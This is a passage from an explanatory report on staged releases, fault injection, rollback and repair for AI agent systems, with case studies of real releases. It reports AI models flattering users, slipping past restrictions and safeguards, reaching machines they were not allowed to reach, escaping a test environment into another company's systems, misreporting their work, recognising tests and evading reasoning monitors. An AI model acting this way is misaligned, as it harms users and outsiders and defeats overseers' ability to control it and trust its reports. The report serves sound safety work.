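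Testers can also plant faults on purpose, a method known as *fault injection*. AWS's *Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends testing three kinds:

- Failures of tools and data sources, such as a search that returns nothing.
- Failures between agents, such as lost, duplicated or late messages, and agents that wait for each other forever.
- Changes in the business process, such as a delayed approval or a new input format. Teams miss these most often because every component still appears to work.

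To compare versions, the shop plants the same fault at the same place in both. It might write "sold in March" into 30 recall plans for each version, then count how many agents act on it and check whether any agent objects and whether any simulated money goes out. If the lead agent makes this mistake on its own in one of every 500 recalls, collecting 30 examples would take about 15,000 ordinary recalls. Reid and colleagues recommend planting faults at handoffs, in memory and in tools, and measuring whether the system stops the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers from it.

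Planted faults show how a tree responds to an error but not how often the error occurs. An invented mistake may also be easier to notice than a plausible one made by a model. Faults copied from real incidents are better, and AWS recommends turning every production failure into a permanent test. It also says that running these tests in an environment shared by several teams finds regressions sooner, while running them in a separate one limits the damage.

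### Whether delegation makes staged release more important

There is a strong argument that it does. One wrong plan in the recall can lead to 410 wrong refunds of 40 dollars each, or 16,400 dollars in total. Testing the agents separately can't rule this out because, as Reid and colleagues argue, a system of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. They also think the gap between simplified simulations and real deployments is wide. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from real work, and it is better to collect it while few tasks are at risk.

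One objection to small canaries is that delegation also makes them less informative. If a shop runs 20 recalls a year, a 5% canary would handle one. That recall includes 40 agents, but their results are related. By the earlier formula for related tasks, with a similarity of ρ = 0.2, they provide about as much information as 4.5 independent results. Encounters between candidates are even rarer. A small canary also limits how many recalls can go wrong, but not how much damage each one can do.

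Delegation makes faults inside individual agents quicker to find. If a fault independently affects one agent run in 1,000, a canary has a 95% chance of including it at least once in 3,000 runs, which takes 3,000 single-agent tasks but only 75 recalls. The objection holds only for faults that depend on the whole tree or on several candidates interacting.

Delegation gives the shop more reason to release in stages and less reason to rely on a small percentage of traffic. The shop should first run a complete set of candidates in isolation and plant faults in that set. On real work, it should limit the size of each task as well as the number of tasks. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* allows for this by treating a canary's workload and scope as limits alongside its traffic. Capping the first recall at 10 orders would limit wrongful payouts to 400 dollars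 instead of 16,400.

Small recalls can also miss faults that appear only in larger ones. The database in the previous section returned at most 100 results per search, and a recall of 10 orders would never reach that limit, so the shop has to repeat its checks each time it allows larger recalls. This recommendation is based on arithmetic and reasoning, since neither Reid and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured how much harm staging prevents in delegation trees.

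### Agents that belong to other organisations

Some agents in a tree may belong to someone else. If the online marketplace pays refunds through its own agent, the shop can't choose that agent's version, inspect its instructions or make it follow the label from the root task. The marketplace may update it without telling anyone. The shop may not even know an agent is there. Reid and colleagues point out that a system built for human customers gains an outside agent whenever a customer uses an AI browser.

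*Recursive Knowledge Synthesis for Multi-LLM Systems* (2026) illustrates the problem on a small scale. The study combined ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot through their free websites during October 2025. The websites didn't let users pin a version, so the researchers had to accept any updates made that month. If results change in such a set-up, it is hard to tell whether the experiment or one of the services caused the change.

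Running the candidate and the current version at the same time gives partial protection, because an update at the marketplace then affects both groups, though it may affect them differently. If the marketplace's agent starts requiring a batch number with each refund, and only the candidate supplies one, the candidate will suddenly look much better. The shop should record the time of every outside call and any version number the marketplace's agent reports. It can also send the same few harmless questions every day and check whether the answers change. If they do, it should analyze the results from before and after the change separately.

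New versions from different organisations can also end up handling the same task by chance. If the marketplace is running its own 5% canary, assigned independently, only 0.25% of the shop's marketplace recalls will involve both candidates. A fault in that combination would probably go unnoticed until both companies had finished their rollouts.

Shadow tests can't safely include the marketplace's live agent, because it might treat a test request as a real instruction to pay. The shop has to simulate the marketplace, and as with simulated customers, the simulation mustn't be too easy to deal with. It should have several versions, including one that answers late, one that rejects valid refunds and one that interprets "refund date" differently. Reid and colleagues consider such simulations less valid than joint tests, in which the organisations put their real agents into a shared test environment.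 They recommend making joint tests a condition of the organisations' agreement. A large marketplace has little reason to accept that condition from one small shop, so the shop will mostly have to rely on limits it can enforce itself, such as a maximum refund and a check of every outside reply against its own orders.

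## Rolling back a version and repairing what it did

When a canary shows that the candidate is worse, the shop has to send new complaints to the earlier version, decide what happens to the complaints the candidate is still handling, and correct the wrong refunds and emails it has already sent. Changing the router does only the first of these, which is the easiest of the three for an agent that pays refunds. Rolling back a chat model without tools mostly requires changing the router, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering 2025 update.

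### What triggers a rollback and who can override it

An automatic trigger withdraws the candidate when a measurement crosses a limit, such as a second refund on one order or a failure rate far above the comparison group's. Someone has to set up the measurements first. AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*, which covers a service for hosting models, states that automatic rollback doesn't work unless the operator has configured alarms.

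Triggers can also fire on good versions. In *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026), the blogger paddo reports that the payment company Stripe deployed its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, or 18%. Stripe never said how many were false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if it only sends new complaints to the earlier version, but much more if it interrupts open complaints or reclaims refunds. The shop can therefore let software redirect new complaints at once and leave the other two decisions to a person. If both versions are failing because the payment company is down, a rollback won't help, and the software should pause refunds for both.

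AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes a release that needs a person's approval before it takes production traffic but rolls back automatically if a check fails. The same arrangement suits agents, letting software reduce the candidate's workload automatically but requiring a person to increase it.

People sometimes have good reason to override an automatic decision. In a summary of an Amazon article, the monitoring company Lumigo (2020) writes that teams can override automated blocks on a release, for example when the release would fix the reported problem. If the shop's candidate closes a gap that let customers claim twice, rolling it back reopens the gap. Someone other than the candidate's developer should decide whether to override a rollback. Reid and colleagues also recommend that people who review agents' work have the authority to stop an agent,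 revoke its tools or force manual operation, because otherwise they can approve actions but not intervene.

### Complaints the candidate is still handling

Suppose the candidate gets 250 complaints a day and each stays open for two days on average. When the shop withdraws the candidate, about 500 complaints are still open, and the shop can deal with them in three ways.

| Option | When it suits | Main drawback |
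|---|---|---|
| Let the candidate finish | The fault is minor, such as stiff emails | The candidate may make more mistakes for days |
| Hand over to the earlier version | The records are enough to continue from | The earlier version may trust the candidate's errors |
| Stop and pass to staff | The fault can cause serious harm | At three minutes each, 500 complaints take 25 hours |

Handing over needs the most preparation. The earlier version should work from the customer's messages, the order and the payment company's records rather than from the candidate's conclusions. It also needs to know what the candidate promised. If the candidate told a customer that no photograph was necessary, the shop should probably honour that, even though the earlier version would have asked for one.

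*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes agents that return to an earlier saved point but keep a short note on what went wrong, which can help them when they try again. In one case, the note marked the assumption that the agent's tools could read a spreadsheet as invalid. That rollback undid no side effects and helped mainly by clearing four dead-end attempts from the agent's context. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together. If an operator restored only the environment, the agent might remember a file that no longer existed.

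Shaikh and colleagues note that restarting an agent from a saved point restores its place in the task, but the agent may not act as it did before because it chooses its actions afresh each time. Their platform therefore sets such tasks aside instead of retrying them.

### Faults that survive the rollback

The restored version may read things the candidate wrote or changed, such as the misleading customer notes described earlier, a shared file or a prompt for future sub-agents. It can then repeat the candidate's mistakes, and the shop may wrongly conclude that the candidate wasn't to blame.

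Ordinary software has this problem too. Willison (2022) quotes a warning from a paper on Amazon's DynamoDB database that the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the release. DynamoDB's engineers therefore upgrade the software, roll it back on purpose and then run functional tests. The shop could do the same by running the earlier version on recorded complaints with the candidate's notes still in memory.

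Restoring memory to its state before the canary would delete the candidate's bad notes, but also customers' new addresses and the record of refunds already paid. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that restored memory can look correct even though the agent has duplicated an action outside it. It is safer to label each note with the version that wrote it and hide the candidate's notes until someone has checked them. Information taken from those notes needs the same label, since the current version may have read one and written its own summary. Reid and colleagues describe taint tracing, which tags data with its origin and passes the tag on at every step. They propose it for malicious instructions, but it would also work for honest mistakes.

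A restore doesn't remove leftovers outside the storage it covers, such as the old event log that made a correct component fail on Shaikh and colleagues' platform. The shop has to find and clear those separately.

### Repairing side effects

How the shop repairs a side effect depends on whether anything can undo it.

| Type | Example from the refund agent | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Closes a complaint too early | Reopen it |
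| Compensable | Refunds 40 cents instead of 40 dollars | Pay the missing $39.60 |
| Irreversible | Emails one customer's address to another | Apologise and warn the customer |

According to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible in classical planning theory if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. A compensating action only offsets the effect, so a customer's bank statement still shows both the original payment and the one that offsets it. If a shop pays a customer too much, the mistake is harder to repair than if it pays too little, because the money has left the shop's control. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can't reverse a commitment to another organisation on its own and has to rely on cooperation, contracts or the law. They suggest agreeing in advance on cancellation periods for high-value commitments.

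**Compensating actions.** The shop first has to find which of the candidate's actions need repair. If the candidate settled 1,000 complaints and mishandled 50 of them, reversing every settlement would harm the 950 customers whose complaints it handled correctly. A program can find underpayments by comparing refunds with order prices, but people have to read the cases where the candidate paid a refund without a photograph.

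The shop should then undo dependent actions in reverse order. If the candidate issued a store credit and then used it for a replacement mug, the shop has to cancel the replacement before it withdraws the credit. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves each operation's inputs, outputs and context, so compensation still works when the original agent is unavailable, as it would be after a rollback.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, use an ordinary program for this step. It logs every tool call, looks up the action that reverses each one (such as "cancel flight" for "book flight"), takes details like the booking reference from the log, and undoes the calls in reverse order. If it finds no matching action, it assumes the tool has no side effects. That assumption is dangerous for emails, so the shop should treat any unclassified tool as irreversible. RAC also starts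 when it detects an error, so it would not undo a mistaken refund of 40 cents that looks like a success.

Repairs and restarts can create duplicate payments. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique identifier and include it in the request. If a second request has the same identifier, the payment system returns the first result without paying again.

This fails if the agent writes the identifier. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point before a payment it had already made through a simulated bank. The agent wrote a new identifier each time, and the bank processed the payment twice in all 10 runs. The 10 runs without a restore produced no duplicates. This was one small setup, but it shows why software outside the agent should create the identifier.

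The shop could build the identifier from the complaint, the item and the purpose of the payment. The identifier must leave out the version number, or the earlier version could repeat the candidate's refund. An identifier based only on the order would wrongly block a refund for a second broken mug. Shaikh and colleagues found five subsystems that produced confident wrong answers because an identifier failed to distinguish between different things.

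A timeout leaves the shop unsure whether a payment went through. *Agent libOS* (2026) blocks automatic retries in such cases until there is enough evidence of what happened. The shop would therefore need to ask the payment company before trying again.

The shop can also delay irreversible actions. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds an email, tells the agent the email is queued, and sends it only once the related actions are ready to become final. In a controlled test, it sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. This result depends on someone having classified the email tool correctly.

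If the shop held each refund for an hour before paying it, about 10 of the candidate's 250 daily refunds would be waiting at any time, and a rollback could cancel them. The shop could notice a burst of duplicate payments within an hour, but it would need longer to learn that customers had started claiming for undamaged mugs.

### How well agents recover in tests

Perera and colleagues tested recovery with a task called "Grand Rollback". An agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it must cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent never succeeded, even with instructions on how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every method failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test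 it. Still, the results suggest that a stronger model doesn't automatically recover better.

Recovery can also involve far too many actions. When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits in a scheduling task with a permanent fault, the system carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. Repairs therefore need a numerical limit, just as ordinary actions do.

Mohammadi and colleagues ran 30 retail customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and planted faults in 30% of tool calls. A task counted as a success only if it left no unfinished or duplicate effects. Atomix succeeded on 17 tasks (57%) and restarting from saved points succeeded on 16 (53%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The other methods, including compensation alone, succeeded on 0–7% of tasks. The fault rate was deliberately extreme, so these figures don't predict success in normal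 use.

Both studies repaired individual failed tasks. Neither withdrew a version that had already completed hundreds of tasks, some of them wrongly, so neither measured how many hidden mistakes an operator would find. *Always-On Agents* says that research on agent memory has not adopted standard measures of recovery, such as how long it takes and how often it succeeds.

### Stopping a delegation tree

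If the shop notices the "sold in March" mistake halfway through the recall and stops the lead agent, the other 39 agents may keep issuing refunds, because each runs as a separate program with its own instructions and permissions. Reid and colleagues recommend *recursive shutdown*, in which a parent agent that has to stop also signals its sub-agents to stop. A crashed agent can't pass on the signal, so the software that launches agents should keep its own list of every agent under the root task.

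Reid and colleagues also recommend caps on how many sub-agents can run at once, and time limits so that orphaned agents eventually stop. The time limit should apply to the whole root task. If each new agent gets a fresh 30 minutes, an orphan can extend the work indefinitely by starting another.

Even after every agent has stopped, a queued message or scheduled payment can still take effect. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that revoking one credential may not affect others derived from it, or operations that a payment company has already accepted. Applied to the recall, their procedure works as follows:

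1. The shop withdraws the root task's permission, so nobody can issue new credentials under it.
2. The payment and email systems refuse any request that depends on that permission.
3. Software accounts for every queued message, scheduled job and operation already accepted.
4. The shop declares the recall stopped only when nothing is missing. If a system doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the shop has waited.

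A worker that also serves another recall can continue that work under the permission it holds for that recall. *VERA* (2026) similarly recommends withdrawing a specific delegation link instead of shutting down everything below it.

Zhu and Wang tested 17 scripted scenarios, and all had the expected outcome, though none used real outside services. When the software only cancelled the task or only withdrew the permission, an action already scheduled still went through. Blocking the action also required a check at the system that would carry it out. Credentials that expire within minutes are a useful backup if the shutdown software fails. None of these measures reverses refunds already paid.

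### When the earlier version is unavailable

The provider may have retired the model that the earlier version used. Running the old prompt and tools on a newer model creates an untested combination. The shop should check the retirement date before a canary starts and prepare a fallback that doesn't need the old model, such as having staff handle complaints. The hosting platform can also remove earlier versions, as Google Cloud does in the cases described in the section on canary releases.

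Changes to data can prevent a rollback too. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a hypothetical service that switches its stored data from XML to JSON. Once the new version has written JSON, an earlier version that reads only XML can't use the new data. With agents, such a mismatch may not even cause an error, as in the earlier example of refund amounts in cents and dollars.

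AWS's solution is to deploy in two phases. The shop would first release a version that can read amounts clearly labelled as dollars or cents, but still writes dollars. Once that version is running everywhere, the shop can release one that writes cents. If the second release fails, the shop can return to the version that reads both, but not to the original.

Having a good earlier state to restore doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. paddo describes an outage on 29 October 2025 at Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers websites. Two versions of its control system processed valid customer settings and produced a configuration that triggered a dormant bug. Microsoft used staged rollouts and had saved a good configuration, but the outage lasted eight and a half hours. According to paddo, Microsoft lacked a test that covered both versions at once.

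## What staged rollouts at AI developers have caught and missed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of releases that went wrong. Companies have little reason to write about a canary that stopped a bad version on its first day, and they can't write about a fault that nobody noticed. Anthropic also said in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. The published cases therefore can't show how often staged rollouts work, but they do show which warning signs appeared and how long people took to act on them.

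### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an update that turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fed people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

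The ChatGPT update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI suspects in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that together they made the model sycophantic. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

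Three checks before the launch gave different signals.

| Check | What it indicated | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good results | None of the launch tests measured sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Ratings and usage figures don't separate helpful answers from flattering ones |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone |

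When users' ratings conflicted with experts' vague unease, OpenAI went with the ratings, and it later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) considers it the company's biggest mistake.

A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. The test counted the same kind of ratings that had helped to train the model, so a version that had learned to please raters was likely to score well. Developers who train a model on one measure need at least one other measure to evaluate it.

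The rollout also took only a day, starting on 24 April and reaching everyone on 25 April. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Most of the harm therefore came after the staged part of the release had ended. If OpenAI had held the update at 1% of users over the weekend, millions of people could still have tried it and complained, while the other 99% kept the old version.

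Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality, even when A/B results look good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional "alpha" stage for users who want to try models early. It also promised to announce small updates, having not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

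### Six faults in Claude and Claude Code

Anthropic's two accounts describe faults that lasted much longer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

- Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse.
- A wrong setting occasionally made models produce tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English reply.
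- A rewrite of the code that picks each next token exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most likely token sometimes disappeared from consideration. An older workaround had hidden this fault, and the engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three more from spring 2026, all in the software around the model in products such as its coding agent, Claude Code:

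- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. This was a deliberate trade-off that users turned out to dislike.
- A change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working but forgot why it had made its earlier choices.
- A new line in the system prompt limited the length of Claude's messages and made its code worse.

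| Fault | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler fault | About 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 and 17 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
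| Limit on message length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

In both years, user complaints were the main early signal, and Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. In 2025 they began in early August, but the company did not start investigating until late that month. One customer objected, in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), that Claude Code users had noticed the decline weeks before the company's notice of 8 September. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on a page of its status site, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the causes. Neither of Anthropic's longer accounts mentions an automatic rollback, so people seem to have made the decisions to withdraw the changes.

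Anthropic already deployed changes to small canary groups first, but this didn't catch the routing fault, partly because the fault initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If it raised the failure rate of those requests by 10 percentage points, the overall failure rate would have risen by only 0.08 points. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.08%, for example, takes roughly 490,000 tasks per group.

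The figure of 0.8% of requests understates how many users were exposed. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the fault lasted had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some fared much worse because the router tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

The routing fault also grew after any canary for the original change would have ended. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how requests were spread across servers. Two days later, in the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but nobody immediately connected the two. Router changes can create new combinations of model and server, so they need their own canary and an entry in the same log as model and prompt changes.

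Anthropic's tests weren't sensitive enough either, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and the final score can still look normal. The compiler fault came and went depending on unrelated factors such as the number of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. To protect customers, the company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made faults harder to reproduce.

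The company missed the 2026 faults mainly because it tested under conditions that differed from its customers'. Many employees used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features. The deleted-reasoning fault passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use, and it affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it even harder to reproduce. Engineers took over a week to find the cause.

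Anthropic's prompt change limiting message length passed several weeks of internal testing. After complaints, the engineers ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had released the change on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse code could easily have blamed the new model.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, who is outside Anthropic, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but it describes matching symptoms. An operator could track a similar measure for each version, such as the number of files an agent reads before its first edit, and use it as they would Bhardwaj's trajectory fingerprints.

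After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. After the 2026 faults, it promised to have more employees use the exact public version and to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make Claude less capable. These promises suggest that gradual rollout had not yet been routine for changes to prompts and settings. The 2025 improvements focused on the systems that run the models. The 2026 faults didn't affect those systems, so they don't show that the improvements failed.

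### OpenAI's internal use of a long-running model

In the GPT-4o case, the signal came after a full public release. In 2026, OpenAI encountered a different kind of failure much earlier, while only some employees had access to the model. This was the long-running model from the section on replay, which had disproved a mathematical conjecture, according to OpenAI's announcement that spring. In July, OpenAI described what happened when staff used the model under monitoring.

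Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached a limit on what they could do, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, employees told it to share the results of a benchmark task only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to publish results in a public code repository, getting past restrictions that should have stopped it. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and kept trying after a safeguard blocked its first attempt.

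OpenAI points out that each step in such a run can look acceptable even though the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It paused access to the model and made four changes:

1. It turned the observed failures into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether the work may continue.
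4. It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

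OpenAI's account is the clearest published example of a limited first stage working as intended, but it doesn't report how long the pause lasted or how many sessions ran before and after it. A finding of "no serious attempt" is much stronger evidence after 100,000 sessions than after 100. Luck also limited the harm from some of the misses that OpenAI rated as low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out.

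### GPT-6 Astra and the versions after it

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with limits on what users could do. It was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the first release allowed defensive work such as checking code for weaknesses but blocked more dangerous requests. Trusted users in a special programme were to get more access later. OpenAI thus staged access to the most dangerous abilities by user group, much as the refund shop raises its agent's payment limit in steps.

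Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors all external work in which Astra uses tools, with a system similar to its internal one. It says this monitoring takes significant computing power.

OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the launch after internal tests. In The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of its task and its permissions, or at telling users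 what work it had done. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) adds that OpenAI had designed the model to be more independent and persistent, and that OpenAI may train later models from the same base.

The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let bad behaviour block a launch. None of these press accounts gives a failure rate or the standard the model failed to meet, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

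OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. The report found that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. The quoted passage compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1.

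Outside testers caught another regression before that release. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received early access on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model with and without the separate software that filters dangerous biology requests. With the filter off, an early variant rarely refused one set of harmful requests, although earlier models had refused them. SecureBio sent its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated variants on 6 November. After the update, the model refused every request in the set.

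Variants with all the safeguards switched on had refused throughout, so a test of the complete product would have missed the problem. This is a good reason to test each safeguard separately as well. Otherwise, a later change to the filter could remove the only safeguard that still worked.

### Internal use as a first canary

When a company gives a new version to employees first, the users are few, and the company can reach them all and withdraw the version without disrupting customers. OpenAI paused access to the long-running model before any member of the public had used it.

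A release to a small number of users can still carry a large risk, because employees' agents may have access to source code, servers and company accounts that no customer's agent can touch. If a company gave a candidate to 200 employees, each of whose agents could destroy work worth $50,000, it could lose up to $10 million. If it instead gave the candidate to 10,000 customers and limited each to one $20 refund, it could lose at most $200,000. In a mild example from OpenAI's replay, a model looking for a missing resource connected to its user's other machines without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach machines belonging to the user's colleagues.

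The effects may also spread beyond the company. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission that its long-running model had made, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts. One of these attempts came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. Nobody was hurt, but the disclosure could not be undone. In a much more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected them to stay inside the test environment.

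Employees are also poor stand-ins for the public. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Engineers who try a model at work are unlikely to ask it for that kind of advice. Likewise, the refund shop's staff can send its agent made-up complaints about broken mugs, but they have no reason to try to get money they aren't owed.

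Claude Code should have been an easier case, since Anthropic's programmers do much the same work as its customers. Employees still missed the faults, partly because they ran a different version. An internal stage should therefore use the same version that customers will get, with no more access than customers' agents will have. If employees need agents with wider access for their own work, that is a separate, possibly riskier deployment that needs its own limits and monitoring. Even a well-run internal stage mainly finds faults that don't depend on who the user is, so a canary with customers should still follow.

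### Who bears the risk of learning through deployment

OpenAI argues that developers have to learn some things from real use because tests never cover everything, which is much the same reason Google gives for canaries. A developer should therefore start with limited, monitored access, pause when something goes wrong, add a test for the failure and expand access only after a fix. The long-running model is good evidence for this view, because its persistence led to failures that tests for shorter tasks had missed.

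The GPT-4o update is weaker evidence that finding faults requires real use. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in that model, and its written principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but its launch tests did not check for it. Real use revealed the problem, but a suitable test could have done so without exposing anyone to it. A developer that relies on deployment to find faults may feel less pressure to write such tests.

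The main objection to staged rollouts is that people outside them bear part of the risk. An employee can choose to try an experimental agent, and a customer can choose to join an alpha test, but Hugging Face had no such choice. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The number comes from a general review of its models' activity, so it doesn't measure harm from staged releases specifically, but it does mean that the group exposed to an agent can be much larger than the group allowed to use it.

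Learning from deployment also depends on noticing failures. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, the model shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did and is better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. thezvi concludes that this kind of monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters. He accepts that monitors which see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage for now. If he is right, a first stage with no detected failures will be weaker evidence of safety with each new model.

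OpenAI has accepted part of the objection for training. In September 2026, a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It used other agents to search its systems for weaknesses, and Business Standard reports that they found some in almost every service that still connected the training environments to the outside. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Like the refund shop's hard limit on payments, removing internet access protects outsiders even when the monitor misses something.

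The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows a limit to OpenAI's own argument. The company's tests had already found that the model exceeded its permissions and misreported its work. Offering it to 1% of users to study what went wrong would mostly have exposed them to those known faults.
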